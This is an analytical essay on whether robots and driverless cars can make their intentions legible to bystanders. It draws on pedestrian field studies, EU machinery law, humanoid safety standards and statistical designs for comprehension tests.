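In both studies, people relied mainly on the vehicle's speed and distance. The Nottingham figures may even be too high, because the researchers particularly invited people who had reacted noticeably to the car.

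The clarity of the display also seems to have had little effect on whether people crossed. Of the 18 survey respondents who judged the eye-like strip, 15 found it unclear. Yet only four of the 520 pedestrians in the videos crossed behind the car, and none of them had seen the strip. Three had seen the smiling face and one had seen no display.

People looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face, the most popular display, and 1.9 seconds when it had no display. They also took longer to cross in front of it, 8.5 seconds instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues think curiosity slowed them down, and some people did pause to take photographs. But 276 of the 520 pedestrians met the car while it showed the face, although each display was in use for about the same time. The crossings must have been busier then, so crowding may also have slowed people down.

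#### Why displays seem to matter less on roads

Many people in the simulator at the University of Leeds stepped out when a car's light wrongly signalled that the car would stop, so they were using the light. People on real roads seem to use displays very little, and several differences between the simulator and real roads could explain this.

One difference between Leeds and Nottingham is how visible the signal was. Participants in Leeds saw a bright light and already knew what it meant, while pedestrians in Nottingham came across an unfamiliar display on their way to lunch or a lecture. Words are even harder to read from a distance. Clamann calculates that "Safe to Cross" would have to be 47 inches (about 1.2 metres) wide for people to read it from 100 feet (about 30 metres), and wider on a moving vehicle. At 20 miles an hour, the campus speed limit in Nottingham, a car covers that distance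 in about 3.4 seconds. Anyone who decided to cross before the car was that close couldn't have used the words.

Three quarters of Clamann's participants saw the display but few used it, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. They may not have needed it. In Nottingham, three of the four crossings were zebra crossings, where British drivers have to give way to people on the crossing, and the car braked gently for everyone who wanted to cross. A "giving way" display adds little when a car is visibly slowing at a zebra crossing. It might add more on a road without a crossing, where people can't assume the car will stop.

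Some people in Nottingham may also have thought the car had a driver. Large and colleagues report that over 80% of the 64 survey respondents didn't believe someone was driving it, but this includes 20 who weren't sure. Only 33 said it was driving itself. In the videos, 63 pedestrians gestured at the car, most of them apparently to say thank you, and it is impossible to tell how many thought they were thanking a driver.

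The two kinds of study also measure different things. In Leeds, researchers observed what people did when the light was wrong. The Nottingham car always gave way, so its display was never wrong. The figures for influence come from what people said afterwards, and people don't always know what they responded to. In Goyal and colleagues' study, for example, distracted pedestrians walked more smoothly around a legible robot but didn't rate it any differently.

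Road tests don't show that people are immune to a wrong display, because pedestrians who meet a display once, unlike participants in Leeds, have had no chance to learn to rely on it. If every robotaxi carried the same reliable display, pedestrians might come to rely on it too. Many pedestrians would welcome a display. Clamann reports that 46% of participants said a display made the decision easier, and most of the suggestions that Large and colleagues received for future driverless cars were for gestures, lights, sounds or other explicit signals.

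### What incident reports leave out

Crash records are a limited source on dangerous misreadings because they mostly describe what vehicles did. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite a June 2015 Google report that its self-driving cars had five minor accidents in 200,000 miles. This rate was nearly ten times the US average for accidents that damage only property, although the cars may not have been at fault. Many small bumps go unreported, so the true difference was probably smaller.

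The accidents may have happened because other drivers misjudged cars that drove unusually, or because those drivers weren't paying attention. Accident counts and findings of fault are not enough to tell which. A driver who runs into the back of a car that stopped for no visible reason may be legally to blame and may also have misread the car.

In the best-known robotaxi accident, a vehicle run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco road in October 2023 after another car had hit them. Brown quotes the company's explanation that the robotaxi detected a collision, stopped, and then tried to pull over, pulling the person about 20 feet (six metres). The main failure was that the robotaxi didn't detect that someone was still there. The company's explanation doesn't cover what people nearby expected, but bystanders who saw the robotaxi stop could reasonably have expected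 it to stay where it was, and anyone who had gone to help would have been in danger when it moved.

To identify a misread intention as a cause, an investigator would need to know what the injured person saw and expected to happen next. Video from the car may show someone stepping into the road, but not whether they thought the car was giving way or hadn't seen the car at all. The person may also have died, or may not remember because of serious injuries.

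Near misses are more likely to go entirely unrecorded. A record of collisions would omit the family at the kerb, who were not hit and are known only because the person in the car was filming. People may not complain, either. One pedestrian at Stanford said they would have reacted very negatively to a human driver who behaved like the car, but they were more forgiving because they found autonomous cars interesting.

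### Why video can't give a rate

*The Halting Problem* uses 70 videos that enthusiasts chose to put online. They might have chosen the most dramatic failures or left out the embarrassing ones, so the videos can't show how often cars mislead people. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024) also draws on videos that people posted online. Pelikan and colleagues avoided this problem by filming whole deliveries, but they picked out clips that illustrated a pattern and didn't count how often it occurred. They also followed the robots with cameras, which may have affected how people behaved. For example, the window cleaner may have said "come on, then" partly for the researcher's benefit.

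Small field experiments can miss rare mistakes. If one pedestrian in 50 would step in front of a driverless car that wasn't going to stop, a study of 67 people would have about a one in four chance of including no such pedestrian.

Observers also notice only the misreadings that change what happens. If a woman crosses in front of a delivery robot because she thinks it has seen her, and a moment later it stops because of a bin, she appears to have read it correctly. She also leaves more confident that such robots can see her. It is just as hard to notice the opposite mistake, in which someone waits for a robot that would have let them pass and both lose a few seconds.

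Most people in these studies met an unfamiliar robot for a few seconds. Workers who share a warehouse with a humanoid such as Digit see the same robot every day, and they can learn how it usually behaves and ask colleagues about it. Brief encounters on a street may therefore not predict well how accurately these workers read its intent.

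## What laws and safety standards require robots to communicate

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell robots in Europe will have to consider whether people can understand what the machines are about to do. On that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Most robots count as machinery, although Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Regulation's requirements never use the word "robot". Machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old rules before that date can stay on sale.

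### The duty to explain planned actions

The closest thing to a legibility requirement is section 1.1.6(g) of the Regulation's Annex III, which lists health and safety requirements for machinery. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. "Where relevant", the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", including "what it is going to do and why". This covers both parts of a robot's intent, its next action and its goal.

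The duty to explain planned actions is narrower than it sounds, because it falls under section 1.1.6 on ergonomics, which aims to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress that operators face. It is one of seven principles that manufacturers must take into account, along with leaving operators enough room to move and not letting the machine set their pace of work. A manufacturer could argue that it has complied if operators find the robot restful to work with, even if they often predict its movements wrongly. Mahler sees the link to ergonomics more favourably, because ergonomics also covers comfort and how well people and machines work together. This gives the duty a wider purpose but doesn't make it a stronger protection against being hit.

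The duty to explain planned actions is also owed only to operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. That includes a worker who wipes down a humanoid at the end of a shift, but not a colleague who only packs boxes beside it. The colleague is an "exposed person" when she is close enough for the robot to put her at risk, as is a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot.

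Bystanders are therefore entitled to an appropriate response from the robot after they do something, but not to an explanation of what it will do next, which they need beforehand. For example, a robot that nods at a passer-by might count as responding to her without showing her which way it will turn.

Mahler suggests the distinction exists because people overseeing a robot may need more detail than people merely near it. Operators may also have other channels, such as a direct connection to the control system. Using those channels is reasonable for technical information, but a manufacturer might then comply by showing the robot's plans on a tablet that only the operator can see. Mahler also finds it odd to focus on operators when the machine works largely by itself, and thinks that roles such as patient or family member may need separate treatment. In a hospital corridor, the patient may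 most need to know where the robot is going.

It is also unclear which robots the duty covers. The Regulation doesn't specify how behaviour evolves, though Mahler thinks it reasonable to assume machine learning could be involved. A robot that keeps learning while in use seems to be covered. A robot whose model stopped learning before it was sold may not be, and one that follows a hand-written program presumably isn't, even if all three move the same way and are equally hard to read.

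Finally, the law gives no way to measure whether a robot meets this duty. "Comprehensible" could mean that every operator understands the robot's plan at once, or that most of them work it out eventually. Annex III does give figures for some other hazards. A lifting rope, for example, must generally be able to hold five times its maximum working load. But engineers have no agreed test for whether people understand a robot. Mahler considers such questions too technical for legislation and would leave them to standards. EU product law usually works this way. The law sets the aim, and a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have complied.

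### Warnings for people near a machine

Other provisions of Annex III do more for people who aren't operators.

| Section | Who gets the information | What the section requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6(g) | Operators | An explanation of planned actions, where relevant |
| 1.2.2 | Exposed persons | In some cases, a sound or light before the machine starts |
| 1.7.1.2 | Anyone a fault may endanger | A sound or light if an unsupervised machine develops a dangerous fault |
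| 1.7.2 | Not specified | Warnings about risks that remain after other measures |
| 3.2.4 | A remote supervisor | Where relevant, a complete view of an autonomous mobile machine's movement, with alerts |
| 3.6.1 | People a remote-controlled machine could hit or crush | Signals of its movements, or some other protection |

The start warning in section 1.2.2 is the most useful model for a legibility rule because it must give people time to act, either by leaving the danger zone or by preventing the machine from starting. A beep half a second before a heavy arm swings would probably fail this requirement, even if people heard it clearly.

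But the manufacturer must provide this warning only if the operator can't check that the danger zone is empty and the control system doesn't block a start while someone is inside. For mobile machinery, section 3.3.1 limits the warning further, to reversing. Reversing is easy to identify in a forklift but harder to identify in a humanoid, which can step sideways or turn on the spot. Digit 5 therefore seems to go beyond this rule by giving alerts before it moves.

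The rules barely cover stopping and restarting, which confused people around self-driving cars. A machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention as long as this doesn't create a hazardous situation, and the rule on restarting doesn't mention a signal. A manufacturer that knows people tend to step in front of its robot when it pauses would have to treat this as a hazard, but one that has never studied how people react to the pauses might not realise there is a hazard.

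Section 1.3.7 applies to anyone who shares a space with a machine, whether or not they work with it directly. Manufacturers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to this shared use of space. Mahler gives the example of a robot so tall that it intimidates patients, children or elderly people. Expressive behaviour could reduce this stress, but a manufacturer can't justify a reassuring gesture by that effect alone, because the section also covers dangerous contact.

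If a remote-controlled machine could hit or crush people in normal use, its manufacturer must provide either signals of its movements or another means of protecting them. Autonomous mobile machines have no matching rule on signals. They must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. An autonomous delivery robot that detects pedestrians can therefore meet this requirement without showing them where it is going.

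### Why information comes last

The European Union requires machine manufacturers to reduce risks in a fixed order. They must first design the machine to remove the hazard or, if that is impossible, to make the risk as small as they can. Next, they must add protective measures, such as guards or sensors that stop the machine. Finally, they must inform users about the risks that remain. For a robot arm that could hit someone's head, the manufacturer might make the arm lighter and slower, then add a sensor that stops it, and then add a light that shows where it will move.

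A light or a spoken warning clearly belongs near the end of this order. Legible motion is harder to place because it is part of the robot's design, yet it does not seem to make the robot inherently safe. It protects only people who see the motion, understand it and get out of the way, whereas a slower arm hits less hard whatever people think it is about to do.

Suppose a person steps into a robot's path once in 1,000 encounters, and the robot detects the person and stops in time in 99% of these cases. There would be one collision in 100,000 encounters. If clearer motion halved the number of people who step into the robot's path, there would be one collision in 200,000. If the manufacturer relied on the clearer motion alone and left out the detection system, there would be one in 2,000.

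Detection also limits the damage if a signal backfires. If people trust the signal so much that they step out twice as often as before, a robot with detection will hit someone once in 50,000 encounters, and one without it once in 500. (These figures assume that people and sensors fail independently. In poor light, they may well fail together.)

The order therefore prevents manufacturers from using legibility to justify weaker protection. It should also rule out legible paths that pass dangerously close to a person, which the mathematical model can produce. The last step is still mandatory where risks remain, as section 1.7.2 requires the necessary warnings. More risk is likely to remain with a humanoid, because it can fall on someone even after it has stopped walking.

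How a manufacturer classifies a signal may affect who checks it. Under the Regulation, a safety function is a part of a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. A wrong signal can increase risk, as the light on the simulated car in Leeds did. If self-learning software on a robot performs a safety function, an outside body must assess that software. Mahler explains that this also brings it under the EU's rules for high-risk AI. A manufacturer that describes the same signal as a courtesy might avoid both the assessment and the high-risk rules, so the law could discourage companies from admitting that people's safety depends on a signal.

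### What the IEEE study group recommends

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's findings on what standards for humanoids should contain. The findings draw on 50 responses to a 12-question survey, which the group sent to specialists in human-robot interaction, experts in related fields and laypeople. One member also interviewed 12 people in the United States, none of them engineers.

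All but one of the survey respondents agreed that a robot's appearance affects communication. When asked how, they most often answered that a humanlike appearance makes people overestimate how well a robot can move, sense and reason, how reliable it is, and how safe it is to stand near. The report doesn't give the number who answered this way, so they may not have been a majority.

Yet when respondents described the minimum a humanoid should be able to do, they most often wanted it to look and communicate like a human. They expected it to understand speech and gestures and hold a basic conversation. Some expected less, and one suggested "the communication capability of a dog". Prather and Keller note that some respondents who warned about excessive expectations had very high ones themselves.

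These views can be consistent, since someone can want a robot that understands speech and still worry about one that only appears to. But they create a problem for designers. The study group advises them to make communication as humanlike as possible so that untrained people understand it intuitively, and also insists that a robot's appearance should match its abilities. A robot with cartoon eyes that can't see follows the first recommendation but violates the second.

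To show a robot's intent, the group suggests:

- lights that work like a car's indicators or mark the robot's path on the floor
- pointing, leaning or turning the head in the direction of movement
- arrows or text on a screen
- short spoken phrases such as "on your left"
- tones before each movement, if these don't tire the people nearby.

It recommends using several of these together, ideally as many as possible. A second signal with the same meaning didn't help people predict what Spot would do, but the group's main reason is accessibility, since a deaf person can't hear a spoken warning and a blind person can't see an arrow. Designers should still check that the extra signals don't distract or confuse everyone else.

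Respondents also wanted robots to show that they have noticed people, for example with a light that changes colour, a nod or the words "I see you". Such a signal could correct one of the most dangerous misreadings, but only if the robot detects people reliably, so Prather and Keller ask for ways to validate detection and handle its failures.

The group's final recommendations include guidelines for motion that signals intent and a standard way of telling users what a robot can do. The group also wants standards to define what light signals mean, and it advises manufacturers to start fitting lights before those standards are ready. Fitting lights early would make it easier to comply later, but until the standards are ready, each company may choose its own meanings.

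The survey is useful for learning what people expect from humanoids, but it can't show which signals work, because respondents gave opinions rather than predicting what a robot would do.

### Standards for robots, and lamps on cars

None of the main international standards being prepared for these robots explicitly includes communicating intent in its published scope. The closest to Digit's situation is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that need active control to stay upright. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes these robots, those for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

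As of June 2026, experts were still reviewing ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, begun in January 2026. The draft is meant to deal with all significant hazards, so it may include warnings. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it could benefit a packer working near a humanoid but not a pedestrian. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

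ISO 13482 covers robots in shops, homes and other non-industrial settings. Its 2014 edition is due to be replaced by *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, whose final draft was awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The draft's scope focuses on physical contact between people and robots, and on the reliability of safety controls. A signal of intent could keep people from coming within the robot's reach, where these protections matter most.

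Shared signals would be most useful in a standard that covered both factories and public places. ISO's working draft 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is intended to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots. A separate working group deals more directly with expressive behaviour. According to HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group aims to develop common terms and technical specifications for how humanoids use gaze, pointing, posture, distance, touch, sound and timing.

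The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval law, so other rules govern the lamps on driverless cars. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise lamps to mark automated driving. The permission did not require the company to fit them. Such a lamp shows that the automated system is driving, but not whether the car will stop. It could help pedestrians who know how these cars behave, but it could also mislead anyone who thinks they always give way.

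*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. While switched on, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one button. The standard would also bar manufacturers from designing humanoids to make users emotionally dependent.

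These rules address the worry that displays of feeling deceive people. They wouldn't help someone predict a humanoid's next step, since a person can know that it is a machine and still walk into its path. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. An earlier draft guideline, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), calls for a standard way of grading humanoids' abilities. Such grades could make people near a robot less likely to overestimate its abilities, if they could see and understand the grades.

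### Should communication be a binding duty?

One can argue that safety should depend only on separation, speed limits and stopping. These measures protect people who are looking at their phones, can't hear, or are too young to understand a signal. Engineers can measure a robot's speed and stopping distance without asking people what they expect it to do. In the hospital that Mahler uses as an example, transport robots could stay in the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where they would meet few patients and the staff are trained.

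Requiring robots to signal could also do harm. People may rely on a signal when it is wrong, and people in a building full of beeping robots would learn to ignore the beeps. Experiments comparing gaze with lights have had conflicting results, so regulators who chose a signal now could easily choose a poor one. Manufacturers might fit whatever light the law required without checking whether anyone understood it.

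These are good reasons not to rely on signals, but weaker reasons not to require any, because the other safety measures have gaps too. Nobody can fence off a pavement, so a robot there depends on detecting people. According to Prather and Keller, existing requirements for collaborative robots are far from setting a target success rate for detecting them. The measures meant to ensure safety without signals therefore also lack an agreed level of performance. A robot that stops still needs to communicate, because people can misread a stop, as the family at the kerb did.

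The law already requires some machines to warn people who don't operate them. A remote-controlled robot must either signal or protect people in another way, while an autonomous robot that moves in the same way only has to be separated from people or detect them. This difference seems hard to justify, because a pedestrian can't tell which kind of robot it is and has the same need to know where it is going.

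A limited duty to communicate therefore seems better than a general demand for expressive robots or no duty. It would apply where untrained people can come within reach of a moving robot, and cover a few planned actions that could hurt them, such as setting off, turning or restarting after a stop. It couldn't cover emergency stops, because the robot doesn't plan them. Manufacturers could choose how to signal the planned actions until there was enough evidence to set a common signal. They would still have to meet every requirement on speed, detection and stopping as if nobody understood the signal.

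## How a legibility requirement could be tested

A requirement that robots signal their planned actions is enforceable only if regulators can tell when a robot has failed to meet it. "People can tell what it will do" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which people, which action or how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a pavement and is about to set off again. A requirement for that moment would need at least five parts.

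| Part | Example | What a maker could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The robot is about to set off | Test only actions that are easy to read |
| Observers | People who have never met the robot, including distracted, young, old and disabled people | Test attentive adults |
| Position | Anywhere within five metres, including behind the robot, by day and night | Test from the best viewpoint |
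| Time | 2.5 seconds before it moves | Count people who understand too late |
| Dangerous misreadings | Fewer than 1% of people enter or stay in its path because they expect it to remain still | Report a good average |

These figures are only examples, and a heavy humanoid would need stricter ones. The time should depend on how long people need to get out of the way. Someone who takes a second to notice and understand a signal, then walks one metre at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second, needs 1.7 seconds in all. Someone who walks half as fast needs 2.4 seconds.

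Researchers sometimes measure earliness as a share of the robot's plan rather than in seconds. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a simulated warehouse robot described its plan step by step, and participants picked its goal from three options or said they didn't know. With the best way of choosing what to mention, 85% of guesses were right after the robot had communicated a fifth of the plan, about two actions. This measure is useful for comparing descriptions, but a fifth of a plan might last one second or thirty, so a safety requirement should use seconds.

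The requirement should specify the intent that a bystander needs to know to make their next decision. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot that announced a left turn with either a yellow light that swept along its side or a small humanoid, mounted on top, that looked left, pointed and said "Turning left". People recognised the announcement 77% of the time with the humanoid and 33% with the light. But the correct answer was only that the robot had "announced to turn", so anyone who thought it was turning right would also have been marked correct, and might then have stepped the wrong way.

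### Finding the right observers

Schreiter and colleagues ran their test twice, with 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich who watched the real robot. People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online and 35% in the museum. Accuracy fell more for the light than for the humanoid. The two groups were different people and answered in different ways, so the robot's physical presence may not explain the whole drop. The museum was still an easier setting than a street, because screens and room dividers kept distractions out and a sound marked the start and end of each message.

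An online test is a cheap way to reject poor signals, but passing one shouldn't be enough for a robot to meet the legibility requirement. Lindblom and Alenljung cite the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn's complaint that experiments rarely show how people would deal with a robot in a real environment.

The people in these studies also differ from the people on a pavement. The youngest participant in either of the Munich studies was 19. Of the 210 people who watched Cohen and colleagues' videos of the four-legged robot Spot, 68% had been to college. Adding a few children or blind people to the sample wouldn't be enough if the tester pooled the results, so each group that the requirement names needs its own limit. If one bystander in 50 is blind, a robot that signals only with a light could score 98% overall even though no blind person understood its signal.

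IEEE, the engineering association whose study group advised on humanoids, is preparing guidance on how to run such studies. Its project P3108, *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, covers how researchers choose and describe volunteers and how they document their measures so that others can repeat the work. The current authorisation dates from 4 November 2025. In *Call for Reviewers*, the group's chair, Bagchi (2026), asked colleagues in May to comment on a draft of 65 to 70 pages, which the group planned to submit for publication this year. One subgroup deals with issues concerning participants, including disability, earlier training and the ethics of studying vulnerable people, according to the IEEE P3108 Working Group's *Recommended Practice for Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*.

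The guidance should make legibility tests easier to compare. But it is a recommended practice, aimed particularly at new researchers, and its stated scope doesn't include a pass mark for robots, so regulators or another standards group would have to set one.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Average accuracy counts a person who steps aside for no reason the same as one who steps in front of the robot.

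Suppose 300 people meet one robot and another 300 meet a second. Thirty people misread the first robot and step aside unnecessarily. Only nine misread the second, but all nine step into its path. People read the second robot correctly more often, 97% of the time against 90%, but it is the only one that puts anyone in danger.

People who test graphic symbols already separate the two kinds of mistake. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* gives the general criteria of a draft American standard, which requires at least 85% correct answers and allows at most 5% "critical confusions", mistakes that could lead someone to do something dangerous. Spot's text display, which 88% of viewers understood, would pass the first criterion. The published results don't show which wrong answers people chose, so nobody can tell from them whether it would pass the second.

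A limit of 5% seems far too loose for a moving machine, since it would let one person in 20 make a dangerous mistake. A robot test also needs a minimum for correct answers or a limit on lost time. Otherwise, a robot that scared everyone off the pavement would get a perfect score. The test should let people answer "don't know" and count waiting as safe, because an unsure person who waits is in no danger.

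*Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* acknowledges that some messages are very unlikely to meet the standard. If a robot can't get a message across within the limit, its maker could have it wait until the path is clear.

### How many people a test needs

If a robot dangerously misleads a share *p* of the people it meets, the chance that it misleads none of *n* independent observers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 299 observers, this is

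$$(1 - 0.01)^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

If 299 people meet the robot for the first time and none misreads it dangerously, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous misreadings is below 1%. This is because a robot with a rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 299 meetings without one. With 298 people, the result just misses the 95% level.

The test would often fail robots that meet the requirement. A robot that misleads one person in 200, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 people without a misreading. A tester could allow one misreading, but would then need 473 people for the same confidence.

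The calculation assumes that the observers are independent and resemble the people the robot will meet. Thirty people who each see the robot ten times don't count as 300, because someone who misreads it once may well do so again, and after the first encounter the robot is no longer new to them. The museum visitors in Munich watched in groups of 5 to 30, so they could have influenced one another. If only 40 of the 299 people approached from behind and none of them misread the robot, the test would rule out only misreading rates above about 7% for that direction. Testing 59 people in each group or position, again with no misreadings, would lower that limit to 5%, which may be a reasonable compromise where testing 299 in each would be too expensive.

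Even a 1% rate of dangerous mistakes is high for a robot on a busy street. If the robot starts moving near 500 strangers a day, it could mislead about five of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take a test of almost 30,000 people with no dangerous mistakes, which no company is likely to attempt. Comprehension tests can expose a bad signal, but they can't show that a robot would be safe without reliable detection and stopping.

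### When the signal is wrong

All 299 people could read the robot perfectly and still be in danger on the day its signal is false. Suppose that happens once in 10,000 encounters and that 35% of people follow the false signal, about the share who were on the road in the Leeds simulator when a car lit up and drove on. Then

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.35 = \frac{3.5}{100{,}000}$$

A person would act on a false signal in about 3.5 of every 100,000 encounters. For a fleet with 20,000 encounters a day, that is about five times a week. Not all of these would lead to collisions, since the robot may detect the person and stop, or the person may jump back.

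The figure depends on several assumptions:

- Every false signal is of the dangerous kind, which promises that the robot will stop or stay still.
- Someone is there to see each one.
- People respond to a robot on a pavement as they did to a virtual car whose light had always been right before. (With 53 people in that experiment, chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 24% to 49%, or 2.4 to 4.9 people per 100,000 encounters.)
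- The signal is no more likely to be wrong in one place than in another.

The last assumption is probably the weakest, because software tends to fail in unusual or crowded scenes. If the signal were wrong ten times as often in crowds, 35 people per 100,000 encounters there would act on a wrong signal.

A complete test would therefore have two stages. In the first, newcomers see correct signals and the tester counts dangerous misreadings. In the second, people used to the signals see a deliberately wrong one, either in virtual reality or from behind a barrier, and the tester counts how many follow it.

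### Learned controllers that generate expression

Researchers have begun to train robot controllers to move legibly. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) started with a controller trained on 200 simulated movements. They then trained two small add-ons, one on the most legible fifth of these movements and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot exaggerates its movement only if another possible target lies inside an ellipse around its route. Otherwise, it takes an almost straight path.

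This applies the finding that exaggeration helps mainly when a direct path would be ambiguous. But Jacquet Crétides and colleagues evaluated it without observers, leaving studies with people to future work. They scored legibility by how far the robot stayed from the wrong target, giving early moments more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes a learned controller with a setting that ranges from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. The researchers also tested this controller only in simulation.

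Language models can now choose a robot's gestures. In *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models*, Hielscher, Scaparro and Arras (2026) described a situation to a model in words, sound or images. The model picked gestures for the humanoid Pepper from a library of more than 30, then adjusted their speed, smoothness and exaggeration. When the input included a knock during a conversation, for example, Pepper greeted the visitor and invited them in. Without the sound, Pepper kept making explanatory gestures to the person in front of it.

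Thirty people completed the study. They rated the adjusted gestures as a better fit for the situation than the unadjusted ones, and the unadjusted ones as a better fit than movements the model had programmed from simple commands. They didn't predict what Pepper would do next. One situation described the robot's energy as very low, and some people commented that they would still expect it to function normally. A weary gesture can fit the description and still lead people to expect a robot to be slower than it is.

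The system's delay and its random variations would matter in a safety test. It took an average of 2.4 seconds to generate a response. A robot at walking pace covers more than three metres in that time, so a gesture could come after the movement it was meant to signal. Hielscher and colleagues also add small random variations to make Pepper seem less repetitive, but a gesture that warns people should look the same every time. However, because the library of basic gestures is fixed, a tester can inspect every one, and the maker can remove any that people misread.

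### Plans that don't match actions

Some *vision-language-action models*, learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into movement, write a plan in words before they act. The robot may not carry out this plan, so showing it on a screen could mislead bystanders about what the robot will do.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied this with simulated robot arms. On familiar tasks the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. An arm whose plan was to pick up the soup might take the cream cheese instead, so a worker who had read the plan would reasonably have predicted the wrong object.

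Driving models have the same problem. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined models that describe the scene, justify a decision, name a manoeuvre such as yielding, and then plan a path. They used about 20,000 scenes from German roads. In a model trained only on example drives, the named manoeuvre matched the planned path 60% of the time. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 74%, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 82.5% but made the paths slightly less accurate. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge the matches, and it had agreed with the majority of human judges in 83 of 94 cases on this question.

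If a car displayed such plans to pedestrians, the display would be wrong about one time in six even with the best of these models, or about 1,750 times as often as the signal in the calculation above. Many of the mismatches would be harmless, but not all. In one scene with a cyclist in the road, the model trained only for accurate paths produced a written plan to slow down but a path that sped up.

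A matching plan also doesn't prove that the plan determined the path. The model could have chosen the path in some other way and written a plan to fit it. Engineers could check by overwriting the plan, for example replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", and seeing whether the path changes. A bystander only needs the plan and path to match, but if they match only because both are right in familiar scenes, they may not match in an unfamiliar one. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, and their best model responded properly in both plan and path in only 7.6% of its answers. The models had never been given edited images before, which may partly explain the low score.

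#### Checking the plan before acting

Wu and colleagues tried to make a robot's movements match its written plan while it was running. Their system generates ten sequences of movements, simulates each, and uses a second AI model to find one whose outcome fits the plan. This raised success rates to 94–97% on familiar tasks. When they changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, the arm succeeded 45% of the time, still over 17 percentage points better than the alternatives.

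To save time, the second model is given only a picture from the start of the task and one of the predicted outcome, so the check misses what the arm does in between, which matters to a bystander. It could approve a movement that ends at the correct can but sweeps the arm through the space where a worker has her hand. The second model can also make mistakes, and the check relied on a simulator that predicted outcomes much better than a robot in a real kitchen could.

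#### Signalling the command instead

A safer source for the signal is the command the motors are about to receive. Learned controllers often produce a short sequence of movements at a time, so the robot could hold the sequence for 2.5 seconds, signal it, and then carry it out. During the wait, the robot could cancel the movement and stay still, but it couldn't replace it with a different one.

The rule is easy to follow when a parked robot is about to set off. It is much harder to follow on the move, because a robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second would have to fix its path almost four metres ahead. The rule therefore suits a few important actions, such as setting off or turning at a junction, better than small corrections. The signal could still be wrong if a wheel slipped or a separate safety system overrode the planned movement, so the robot should record what it signalled and what it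 then did.

#### Withdrawing an uncertain signal

If the controller hasn't settled on an action, the robot should stay still and signal nothing. One way to check whether it has settled is to generate several possible movements, as Wu and colleagues do. If seven of ten sequences turn left and three turn right, it would be too early to turn on a left-hand light. Even if all ten agree, that isn't proof, because a model can be consistently wrong.

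If a robot may move without a signal, its maker could abuse this by having it signal only when the action is already obvious. The requirement should therefore limit how often a robot may move without a signal.

#### Retesting after an update

A software update can break the link between a light and the robot's movement without changing how the light looks. A company could check this link without human participants by running 30,000 varied encounters in simulation after each update. If the signal matched the movement in every one, the company could be 95% confident that mismatches occur in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters under the simulated conditions. It would then need to compare the simulation with records from real robots.

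The test with 299 people has to be repeated only when an update changes what people see or hear. This gives lights and words an advantage over learned legible motion, because almost any update to a learned controller can change how the robot moves.

### Objections

#### People will learn the robot's habits

Teaching helps people learn a robot's habits. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that people tended to better remember how a robot made decisions if they explained examples to themselves and studied deliberately wrong ones. More complicated rules were harder to learn. For a warehouse crew who work with the same humanoid every day, a test after a week's training may be fairer than one on first sight.

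This doesn't help a pedestrian who meets the robot once, or a colleague whose knowledge of the robot is out of date after an update. Trained workers might need fewer comprehension tests, but they need the staged failure more than anyone, because they are the most likely to have stopped checking the signal.

#### Developers will optimise for the test

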